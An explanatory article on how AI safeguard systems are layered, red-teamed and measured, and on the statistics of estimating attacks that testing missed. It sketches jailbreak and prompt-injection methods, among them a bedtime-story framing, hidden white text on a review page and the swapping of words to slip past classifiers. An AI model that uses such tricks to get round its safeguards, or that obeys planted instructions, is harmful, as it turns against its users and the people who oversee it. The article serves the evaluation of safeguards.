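# Why new attacks get past tested AI safeguards, and how to judge the fixes

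## What AI safeguards are and how they are tested before release

AI safeguards are the measures a developer builds into and around an AI system to stop it from giving prohibited help or taking prohibited actions. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text, and some of what they learn would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Developers want to withhold that knowledge and offer the rest. No single measure does this reliably, so they combine several, which together form the safeguard system. They train the model to refuse prohibited requests, run smaller programs that check the text going in and out, restrict who may use which abilities, and look for misuse afterwards.

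Before a release, the developer and outside testers try to break this system, which is called red teaming. The developer then publishes the results, usually in a document called a system card. After release, people still find attacks that the testers missed.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a dangerous virus easier to grow. Typically, the request first goes through an input classifier, a smaller automated system that blocks requests it classes as harmful before they reach the model. If the request passes, the model will probably decline, because its developer has trained it on many such requests. If the model starts to answer anyway, an output classifier checks the answer as it is generated and can cut it off. The developer also keeps a record for each account, and a user who repeatedly asks the same question may lose access. Automated systems and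 sometimes staff later review past conversations for patterns that no single message reveals, such as a dangerous project split into twenty harmless-looking questions.

Real products depart from this scheme. The first classifiers that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, put around its models checked inputs and outputs separately. Testers got past them by having the model replace dangerous words with harmless ones, so that the answer looked innocent on its own. Anthropic then replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange" classifier that checks the answer together with the question. This cut successful attacks by more than half but raised computing costs by 50 percent. To reduce those costs, Anthropic added a cheaper filter that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer) to pick out suspicious exchanges, and only these go to the exchange classifier.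 The complete system adds about 1 percent to computing costs.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a two-step safeguard. A fast classifier first checks only whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model trained on OpenAI's safety policy determines which category of threat, if any, the answer falls under, and blocks answers in the high-risk categories. In some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the answering model's activations as it writes and can withhold the answer until a separate check clears it.

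Instead of refusing a blocked request, a company can have a weaker model answer it. When the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 detect a cybersecurity request, Anthropic has Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answer it. Companies also vary the safeguards by customer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI gives vetted security researchers and life-science organisations some kinds of help that it blocks for everyone else.

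An attacker has to get past every layer, which should give the system much of its strength. If a classifier misses one attack in ten and the model's own training also misses one in ten, the two together miss one in a hundred, as long as their errors are independent. Often they won't be, since a disguise that fools the model may fool the classifier for the same reason. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make their mistakes less alike.

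Layers also block some harmless requests. These mistakes are called false positives, and a developer can nearly always catch more attacks by accepting more of them. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately widened what it calls the "safety margin", a band of probably harmless cybersecurity requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. SecureBio, a group that tests AI models for biological risk, measured how OpenAI's models handled both harmful and harmless requests. GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed only 95.3 percent of the harmless ones, down from 99 percent.

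### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a bakery might instruct its chatbot to keep its recipes secret. The chatbot refuses when a customer asks for the rye bread recipe. The customer then asks for a bedtime story in which an old baker teaches an apprentice to make the same bread, including the quantities, and the chatbot writes a story that contains the recipe.

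A jailbreak is narrow if it works for only one prohibited request and universal if it works across a wide range of them. Jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness belong to the same attack family. For example, prompts that ask for prohibited information in the form of a bedtime story, a play or a letter from a grandmother are one family if they all exploit the same weakness. A novel attack is one from a family that the tests before release did not include.

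Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains why for cybersecurity. A serious intrusion takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one has to do much more work and gets worse results. Jailbreaks can also lower the quality of the model's answers. On a test of doctoral-level science questions, Anthropic saw a model's score fall from 74 percent to as low as 32 percent under some jailbreaks. Others lowered the score less, and Anthropic concluded that attackers could probably find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

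In a prompt injection attack, the victim is the model's user. The attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to make it act against the user's wishes. For example, a traveller asks an assistant to choose a hotel from a page of reviews. One hotel's owner has added white text on a white background, telling any AI that reads the page to recommend that hotel. The assistant does so, and the traveller never learns why. If an assistant can send email or spend money, the same kind of attack can lead to stolen data or an unauthorised payment.

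### What testers do, and what they bring back

Some tests published before or around a release do not test safeguards. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, switched off the cyber safeguards to see how well the models could attack a simulated company network. Such a result indicates how much is at stake if the safeguards fail, but not how often they will fail.

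The simplest way to test the safeguards themselves is to run a fixed list of attacks and measure the percentage refused. On OpenAI's lists, GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3 percent of the high-risk biology prompts (95 percent confidence interval 95.6 to 98.7) and 91.5 percent of the cybersecurity prompts. OpenAI had told attacker programs to write the biology prompts specifically to defeat its earlier models, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months before Astra, refused 5.8 percent of them. A score therefore depends on the list as well as the model. OpenAI also ran these tests without the classifiers that surround the model in ChatGPT, so the scores don't measure how likely an attack on the product is to succeed. A list written without regard to the safeguard under test is a static test. An adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to how that safeguard behaves, is usually a harder test.

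In an automated search for new attacks, a program proposes an attack, observes the result and tries again, many thousands of times. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about eighty years on a single graphics chip, to look for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. Such a search produces a set of working attacks, each with an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. The best jailbreak OpenAI found barely reduced the model's abilities. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0 percent of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0 percent of the time. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, which reduced this particular attack's success rate to zero.

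Hired experts mostly deliver a list of findings. Four private firms tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month and could see details of the safeguards that ordinary customers can't, including the classifiers' decisions in real time. OpenAI dealt with everything they found before launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is the newest example with full dates. SecureBio got access on October 26, 2026 and delivered its first findings four days later. With the outer classifiers switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all, and released the model on November 17. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so a tester with access only to the finished product would have missed the weakness in the model itself.

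Government testers often report how long they took to first break a system's safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) follows a red team at the AI Security Institute that got hacking tips out of OpenAI's then newest chatbot in about six hours. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the leader of that team, gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, so a time means little unless the topic is given. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute had still managed to break the safeguards of every system it had tested. When it tested GPT-5.6, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every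 round, often within hours, and it expected further testing to find similar ones even after OpenAI had dealt with those it reported.

A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they find, and the organiser has to decide beforehand what counts as a success. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an early programme in which 183 people tried to make a prototype answer ten forbidden questions. A jailbreak counted as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. A public challenge drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. Two others passed all eight with a collection of separate tricks, so a system with no known universal jailbreak can still answer every forbidden question.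 Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which runs continuously, pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak.

When a bounty finds no way past the safeguards, the developer reports how many hours testers spent trying. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* quotes Anthropic's figure of over 1,000 hours for that model. The figure measures effort, and how reassuring it is depends on who the testers were and what they were allowed to see.

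### The worn brake and the picked lock

A random failure is one that occurs at some rate in ordinary use. Car brakes wear out, for example, and among a million cars a certain number of brakes will fail each year. An engineer who has watched a test fleet can predict that number fairly well, because next year's driving will resemble this year's and nobody is searching for the weakest brakes.

Language models fail in this way too. To estimate how often, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each. From these replies, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 would break its rules on harassment. When OpenAI tested the method on an older model whose actual rate of violations it knew, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.2, which is accurate enough for planning.

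A lock, by contrast, may withstand years of people rattling the door and then open in a minute for a burglar who has studied it. The same trick will work on that lock again and on every other lock of the same make, and other burglars can learn it. This is an adversarial failure, one that somebody looks for and then repeats. The number of burglaries depends on who is trying and how far the trick has spread, so counting ordinary visitors can't reveal that number.

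In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts against its newer classifiers, Anthropic's red teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, which the company reports as a rate of 0.005 per thousand queries. A similar failure rate for a brake would predict how often it fails in use, but this rate doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed, because a person who knows the vulnerability doesn't need 198,000 tries to exploit it. The result does show that the vulnerability took a lot of work to find. The testers also found no universal jailbreak, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the system, defines strictly as an attack that gets answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an unguarded model.

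Attacks also depend partly on chance, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. An attack that works one time in twenty has about a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>) of succeeding at least once in fifty independent tries. This is why account limits belong in a safeguard system. They can't fix the weakness an attack exploits, but they can make it hard to try the attack fifty times.

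### Three judgements

Someone deciding whether to rely on such a system has to make three judgements, based on different evidence and sometimes months apart.

Before release, the developer reports a percentage, a number of hours of testing without a successful attack, or a list of findings that it says it has dealt with. The reader has to decide how far this claim supports any conclusion about attacks that nobody has tried.

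When someone reports a working attack after release, the main questions are what it lets people do that they couldn't do before, how many kinds of request it works on, and how easily others could find it. The headline can be the same whether a jailbreak yields one dangerous recipe or all of them.

The developer then announces a fix, a change to the safeguard system made in response to the attack. The fix may have removed the weakness, or it may only block the wording in the report. The reader needs to know which it does, how many harmless requests the changed system now blocks, and whether the residual risk (the expected harm that remains despite all the safeguards) is low enough to keep the system in use.

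## What a claim of 99.6 percent handled does and does not say

Suppose a developer announces that its safeguard system handles 99.6 percent of attacks. The figure is an example, although several published results round to it. Its meaning depends on what the developer counted, which attacks it tried, who decided whether each attack had worked, and which version of the system it tested. Differences in these can change the failure rate a hundredfold for the same model.

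The word "handled" needs a definition too. It could mean that the safeguard system refused the request, cut off the answer or passed the request to a weaker model, which may still give some help. A developer could even count an attack that got a full answer as handled if monitoring flagged the account the next day.

### Percent of what

Suppose 100 people attack a system ten times each, and four of them succeed once each. The system has handled 99.6 percent of attempts but only 96 percent of attackers. If each of the four needed only one success, the system has failed to prevent four harmful tasks.

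Research papers often use a different measure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the attack success rate in jailbreak studies is usually the share of forbidden requests that got an answer, so a researcher can raise it by allowing more tries per request. In an earlier study they examine, a new attack scored 89 percent and an established one 31 percent, but the new attack was scored on the best of 392 responses per request and the established one on a single response. With 392 tries, an attack that works one time in a hundred succeeds on 98 percent of requests.

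Changing the number of tries can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on a small open model. One rewrote the request, using five parallel searches, and succeeded 64 percent of the time. The other wrapped the request in a science-fiction story and succeeded 32 percent of the time with one try. When they gave the story attack five tries and the rewriting attack only one search, the story attack succeeded 66 percent of the time and the rewriting attack 16 percent.

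With prompt injections, the tester also has to decide whether to count attacks that the model never read. In tests of its browser extension, Anthropic counted only the attacks each model encountered. This is the stricter choice, since an assistant that never opens the page containing an attack hasn't resisted it.

Completing a dangerous project is harder for an attacker than getting one answer, because the project needs many answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* includes a simple model in which an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and so a 0.6 percent chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step project. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which the paper describes as a simplification. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, however low the average success rate per request is.

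### Which attacks

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used automated attacks to try to get Claude Fable 5 to answer 7,826 harmful requests. Persuasion, which reframes each request once and doesn't react to the model's reply, worked on 33 of them, or 0.42 percent, so by this measure Fable 5 handled 99.6 percent. A tree search, in which the attacking program tries several versions of a request, drops the weak ones and revises the rest, worked on 393, or 5.0 percent. Fixed disguises such as encodings and role-play templates worked in 17 of 46,956 attempts, or 0.04 percent.

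Pooling these three results would give 99.3 percent, because three quarters of the attempts used disguises that almost never work. Running the disguises a second time with the same result would raise the pooled figure to 99.6 percent, but one tree search in twenty would still succeed against Fable 5.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show a similar gap. The model got a perfect score on known prompt injections that arrived through connected services, but scored 91.0 percent on stronger versions that OpenAI wrote for web search and function calls. Scores also depend on how the attacks were developed. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the other models on one prompt-injection benchmark, because Gemini was one of the models that people developed the benchmark's attacks against.

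Some lists of "harmful" requests contain harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues looked through 160 prompts from an earlier study and found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activity, only one clearly broke the OpenAI policy it was supposed to break. A model that refuses such requests gets credit for false positives.

### Who decided whether the attack worked

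Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models and had three automated graders judge the answers. One attack, which translated the requests into less common languages, succeeded 96.0 percent of the time according to a program that looked for stock refusal phrases. A language model that also checked how specific and convincing each answer was put the figure at 2.7 percent. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed just translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps an attacker.

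Neither grader is consistently stricter than the other, so a reader can't correct for the difference by adjusting every score in the same direction. The science-fiction attack scored zero with a trained classifier and 37.3 percent with the language model, while the translation attack scored far higher with the classifier.

Franco used five judge models from five companies and counted a success only if at least four agreed. Under this rule, Fable 5 had a failure rate of 2.7 percent for persuasion and tree search together. Requiring only one judge would have raised the rate to 4.5 percent, and requiring all five would have lowered it to 0.8 percent. Judges also have to read each answer to the end, because in a sample of confirmed successes against the later Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the answers opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied what the attacker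 wanted.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of grading errors. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it mistakes for successes. On average, the measured rate will be

*t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

When *a* is very small, the grader's errors can obscure it. Suppose no attack works, but the grader wrongly marks 0.4 percent of them as successes. The developer would report 99.6 percent handled. The developer would report the same figure if 1 percent of attacks worked and the grader missed 60 percent of those.

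Errors of this size are realistic. After the public challenge described earlier, Anthropic found that an improved grading procedure would have changed the outcome of 0.26 percent of submissions. An error that small hardly matters for a system that fails 5 percent of the time, but it is more than half of the 0.4 percent failure rate implied by a 99.6 percent claim. A developer making such a claim should have people check a sample of the grades, including those for attacks graded as unsuccessful.

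### Which version, and in what setting

Fable 5 handled 99.6 percent of persuasion attacks, but against its successor, Fable 5.1, Franco's persuasion attacks succeeded 7.6 percent of the time, eighteen times as often as against Fable 5. Part of the increase may come from Franco's switch to a newer attacking program. On requests that endanger children, however, the success rate of tree search fell from 10.2 to 5.5 percent.

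The same version of a model can also resist attacks well in one product and badly in another. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 prompt-injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with extra safeguards.

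Some tests leave out part of the safeguard system. OpenAI's refusal tests, for example, left out the classifiers. The standing instructions that a product gives its model also affect how it responds. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the instructions it receives on Anthropic's own website.

### From one try to many

Suppose the developer tried 1,000 prompts, drawn fairly from the attacks that matter, and four worked. Allowing for chance, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 0.11 to 1.02 percent, so the system might fail anywhere from once in 900 attacks to once in 100. The interval applies only to attacks like those tested, and any claim about novel attacks needs a separate argument.

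If each try has an independent 0.4 percent chance of working, the probability of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − 0.996<sup>*k*</sup>.

If each try independently has a 0.4 percent chance of success, an attacker has a 33 percent chance of succeeding at least once within 100 tries, 50 percent within 173 and 90 percent within 575. Across the confidence interval, the number of tries needed for a 50 percent chance ranges from 68 to about 630. If attackers make ten million attempts in total, about 40,000 will succeed.

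An attacker who loses each account after 20 tries has a 7.7 percent chance of succeeding with each one, and needs nine accounts for an even chance of success. How much protection this account limit gives depends on how hard it is to open a new account.

A test that tries each request only once can miss harmful answers that appear when the request is repeated. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, in plain words and once each, and none of the three graders found a harmful answer. They then collected 100 answers to each request, using the same wording. This time the language-model grader found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand found one for about 42 percent. Larger, newer models may behave differently, but a developer who had tested Llama 2 with single tries would have reported that it handled 100 percent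 of the requests.

### Four failures in one place

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that attackers learn nothing from a failed try, but real attacks don't work that way. Suppose the 1,000 test prompts come from 250 attack families, with four prompts in each. System A fails on one prompt in each of four families, and System B fails on all four prompts in a single family, so both score 99.6 percent. If the prompts represent their families well, an attacker who knows B's weak family succeeds every time, while one who knows a weak family of A still fails with three wordings out of four.

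B looks safer than A if we count attackers instead of prompts. If 250 attackers each take a different attack family and make four attempts, four of them get into A but only one gets into B. B keeps this advantage only until that attacker tells the others what worked.

Clustering also makes the test less informative than its size suggests. If the prompts in a family always succeed or fail together, the developer has in effect run 250 tests and seen one failure. The confidence interval then runs from 0.01 to 2.2 percent, about twice as wide as before.

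Two of Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 from July 2026 closely resemble this invented pair. An attacking program made 200 attempts to plant hidden instructions in each scenario. In coding, 0.41 percent of the attempts worked, spread over 8 of 40 scenarios. In tasks where the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.39 percent worked, all in one of 14 scenarios. Both figures are for the model without extended reasoning or extra safeguards. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of working, about 22 of the coding scenarios and 8 of the computer-use scenarios would have had at least one success.

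In the one weak computer-use scenario, about 11 of the 200 attempts worked. At that rate an attacker has an even chance of success after 13 tries, compared with 178 at the overall average rate. Anthropic then switched on an extra safeguard that inspects incoming material. It cut the success rate in coding to 0.18 percent but had no measurable effect in computer use, where the average was already low. There was one more success than before, for a rate of 0.43 percent, and all the successes were still in a single scenario.

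Reporting how often attacks succeed within a given number of attempts gives a reader some of this information. The Opus 5 system card reports this for several models on an outside prompt-injection benchmark. For an older model, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from another test, run by the security firm Gray Swan. The table compares these figures with the formula's predictions based on the single-attempt success rate.

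| Model | One try | Number of tries | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The measured figure is lower than the formula's every time, though for Opus 5 rounding could account for much of the gap. Such a gap appears when some scenarios are weaker than others. Suppose the safeguards fail 40 percent of the time in 1 percent of scenarios and never fail in the rest. The average success rate for one try is then 0.4 percent. An attacker stuck with a randomly chosen scenario has just under a 1 percent chance of success after ten tries, and further tries add almost nothing. An attacker who can pick a weak scenario has a 99 percent chance within ten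 tries. The formula therefore overstates the risk from attackers who choose at random and greatly understates the risk from those who know which scenarios are weak.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes a related pattern in both mathematics problems and jailbreaks. If a single prompt has a fixed chance of success on each try, the probability that every try has failed shrinks by the same factor each time. The average success rate over many prompts approaches 100 percent much more slowly, following a power law, as one would expect if some prompts are far harder than others.

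The average success rate for one try can also stay the same while the success rate over many tries changes. Chouldechova and colleagues varied how randomly two Llama 2 models chose their words. A single try succeeded about 20 percent of the time at nearly every setting, but success within 49 tries rose with randomness. At the more random settings, more requests had a small chance of success instead of practically none, and 49 tries are often enough for a small chance to produce a success.

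### The 2025 test of Constitutional Classifiers

In February 2025 Anthropic reported that an improved version of its first classifiers had cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. Both figures are percentages of 10,000 prompts, which Anthropic generated by combining published jailbreaks, tricks its own testers had found, and transformations such as ciphers and translation. All the prompts were aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons.

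The 86 percent is less alarming than it looks because Anthropic had removed every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training. That left a list with a high proportion of attacks that worked, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users break the model.

Anthropic tested whether the classifiers could stop unfamiliar attacks by setting aside 5,681 attempts using tricks and transformations missing from the classifiers' training data. This was a harder test than repeating familiar attacks, although the tricks still came from published work and Anthropic's own testers. The score may also have been inflated because Anthropic chose the blocking thresholds that caught the most attacks in its jailbreak data, within limits on how many harmless requests they could block.

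A language model graded the answers. It counted an attack as successful only if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answer, including two harmful ones. An answer that gave only one harmful detail, even a crucial one, therefore counted as handled.

With 10,000 prompts, the sampling error is small, about 0.4 percentage points either way. But 4.4 percent of 10,000 is 440 working prompts, and the number of weaknesses they share matters most. Anthropic checked the worst case and found that no single transformation got answers to all ten questions. On the day it announced these results, it opened a system of the same design to the public, in the challenge described earlier. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants, including the one with the universal jailbreak, did in the next two. The automated test had measured resistance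 to a long list of attacks fairly well, but it could not show what people would find once they were free to change their attacks.

### What the score costs harmless users

A system that refuses everything handles 100 percent of attacks. In Anthropic's earlier bounty programme, 183 people failed to break a prototype, but it refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on the company's website, so we can learn little from its record about a product that people could use.

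The improved version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is 19 conversations, too few to rule out chance, and the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Even this low rate matters because attacks are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, the classifiers block about 38 harmless conversations for every attack.

Refusals can also make a model look harder to break than it is. In Franco's tests, Fable 5 gave no reply to 44 percent of the persuasion and tree-search attempts, while Claude Opus 4.8 gave none to 9 percent. Tree search succeeded in 5.0 percent of all attempts against Fable 5 and 8.5 percent against Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, the rates were 9.7 and 10.1 percent, so nearly all of Fable 5's advantage against tree search came from replying less often. Fable 5 kept a real advantage against persuasion,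 which succeeded 0.7 percent of the time against it and 3.1 percent against Opus 4.8.

Not responding is a good way to handle an attack, but it is a problem when it also happens to honest users, and a test made up entirely of attacks can't show how often it does. OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It also acknowledges the friction for harmless users and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Whether the tenfold increase is an improvement depends on how much of the blocked activity was harmful. A claim of 99.6 percent handled should therefore come with two false-positive rates for the same version at the same thresholds, one for ordinary traffic and one for the chemists and security engineers whose legitimate questions most resemble an attack.

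## Estimating the failures that testing did not find

Many tests end with no successful attacks, but few people would believe a failure rate of zero. The developer can estimate how high the true rate might be, and sometimes how many future successes will come from kinds of attack that no tester has seen. Medical researchers, ecologists and aircraft engineers have methods for making such estimates, and researchers have recently developed some for language models.

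### No failures in *n* trials

Suppose a safeguard system fails with the same probability *p* on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* were so high that this chance fell below 5 percent, a clean test would be a surprising piece of luck, so a tester who sees one can rule out such values of *p* with 95 percent confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about

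3/*n*,

which is accurate enough once *n* is above 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

By this rule, the 200 prompt injections that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood in a coding environment support an upper bound of 1.5 percent on the failure rate. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in those trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6 in 100,000, and the developer then needs about 470,000 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring the bound back below 1 in 100,000.

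Clustered prompts and unreliable graders weaken this bound too. If the 300,000 prompts are 10,000 attacks, each in thirty wordings that succeed or fail together, the lowest bound the developer can claim is 3 in 10,000. A grader that misses 60 percent of successful attacks raises the bound from 3/*n* to 7.5/*n*.

### What aircraft software taught about very low rates

Regulators ask for critical systems on airliners to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show before a system enters service that its software is this reliable. They assumed an observer who knows nothing about the software except that it has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing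 is

*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 10 percent chance of running another 9,000. To give even odds that it will run for a billion hours without failing, an observer must first watch it do so for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, reached the same conclusion by a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long engineers would have to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight to see a single failure. The expected time is more than a million years with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Models that predict reliability from a program's history of repairs don't shorten the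 testing enough to help.

An observer who has other evidence can start with more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found that this is rarely enough to support a claim of very high reliability. Suppose a company's last ten products were all reliable enough. If the eleventh is comparable, and the observer knew nothing about the company beforehand, the chance that it is also reliable enough is 11/12, or about 92 percent. (The general formula is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* successes out of *n*.) That is far from the near-certainty that a one-in-a-billion claim needs. In another of their examples, an assessor wants an even chance of a million hours without failure but is prepared to test for only a thousand. The assessor essentially has to believe before the test starts that the system is that reliable. Using several separately written programs as backups for one another also helps less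 than one might expect, because some inputs are hard for all of them.

Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run prompts much faster than any one attacker could type them. A flight computer processes ten or more inputs a second, so a realistic test of a billion hours involves an enormous number of inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a month, and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall from over a million years to 16 days. Running 300,000 trials on a language model is feasible for the same reason.

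In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, and that confidence now depended more on whether the test equipment and the method of judging results could be trusted. Confidence in AI safeguards likewise depends on whether the automated graders that judge them can be trusted. At the 0.26 percent error rate of Anthropic's public challenge, 300,000 answers would include about 780 wrong grades, while a system that fails once in 100,000 trials would produce only three real failures.

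Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who had taken a fixed numerical limit from their earlier paper. The lowest failure rate that testing can support depends on the system and on how much evidence people can collect. A claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for a clearly described set of prompts is modest by these standards, and ordinary testing can support it.

### Families seen only once

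The rule of three is for tests with no failures. When testers have recorded many successful attacks, the record also contains information about the attacks they haven't found. Ecologists have the same problem when they catch butterflies and want to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. The statistician I. J. Good published an answer in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If *N* is the number of butterflies caught and *n*<sub>1</sub> is the number of species caught exactly once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about

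*n*<sub>1</sub> / *N*.

This is called the Good-Turing estimate. If we shuffle the record of catches, the last butterfly is the first of its species only if that species appears once in the record. The share of such butterflies in the record is *n*<sub>1</sub>/*N*, and the next butterfly caught should belong to a new species about as often.

In red teaming, attack families take the place of species. Suppose testers record 500 successful attacks in 40 families, and 12 of the families appear only once. The chance that their next success comes from an unseen family is about 12/500, or 2.4 percent. If one attempt in 250 succeeds, the chance that the next attempt succeeds and comes from an unseen family is about 1 in 10,000.

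The estimate doesn't show how many families remain unseen, because the 2.4 percent could belong to one family or be spread over a thousand very rare ones. The estimate also depends on how broadly the developer defines a family. A developer who treats every new wording as a separate family will have 500 families seen once and an estimate of 100 percent. One who puts everything into five broad families will probably have none seen once, so the formula will give zero. The developer therefore has to define families by the weakness they exploit, and do so before counting.

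The 500 successes also have to be independent draws from the same source. Red teamers' successes aren't, because a tester who discovers a trick usually tries variations of it. This can make the estimate far too low. Suppose 40 testers each find a different family and submit a dozen variants of it. The record then has 480 successes and no family seen only once, so the estimate is zero. If the developer instead counts each tester's family once, all 40 families appear once in 40 discoveries, and the estimate is 100 percent. The second figure is much closer to the truth, since every tester found something new.

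### Residual risk in fuzzing

Software testers have used the Good-Turing estimate in fuzzing, a kind of automated testing in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs and watches for crashes. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains how to use it when a fuzzer has found no bugs at all. In that case there are no bugs to sort into species, so the tester counts pieces of the program's code instead. Marcel Böhme, who set out this approach in *STADS* (2018), reasoned that an input that triggers a new bug must also do something new in the program. The chance that the next input does anything new is therefore an upper bound on the chance that it reveals a bug, which fuzzing researchers call the residual risk. (Elsewhere in these pages, residual risk means expected harm.)

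When the inputs are independent, the standard estimate tends to be too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary program that has one long, rarely used branch. After 99 runs, four pieces of code have been used exactly once, so the estimate is 4/99, or about 4 percent. The hundredth run enters the long branch and uses more than a thousand new pieces of code. The estimate jumps to 10.21, even though a probability can't exceed 1.

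Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one piece of code seen only once. The example has three such runs, so the estimate is 3 percent. They tested this method on eight real programs, with 24 hours of fuzzing and 20 repetitions for each. Its median error was a fifth of the standard estimate's. In one test on FreeType, a program for drawing fonts, their method predicted after 24 hours that 59 runs would reach new code if the fuzzer did as many runs again, and 58 did. The standard estimate would have predicted 425. Their method was less reliable with smaller counts. In a test on another program, after six hours it predicted nine such runs, and there was one.

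An estimate that is too high wastes testing time but doesn't make the program seem safer than it is. Most modern fuzzers, however, keep any input that reaches new code and generate variations of it, which are more likely to get further into the program. The chance of finding a particular bug therefore rises during the test, so an estimate based on earlier inputs understates the remaining risk.

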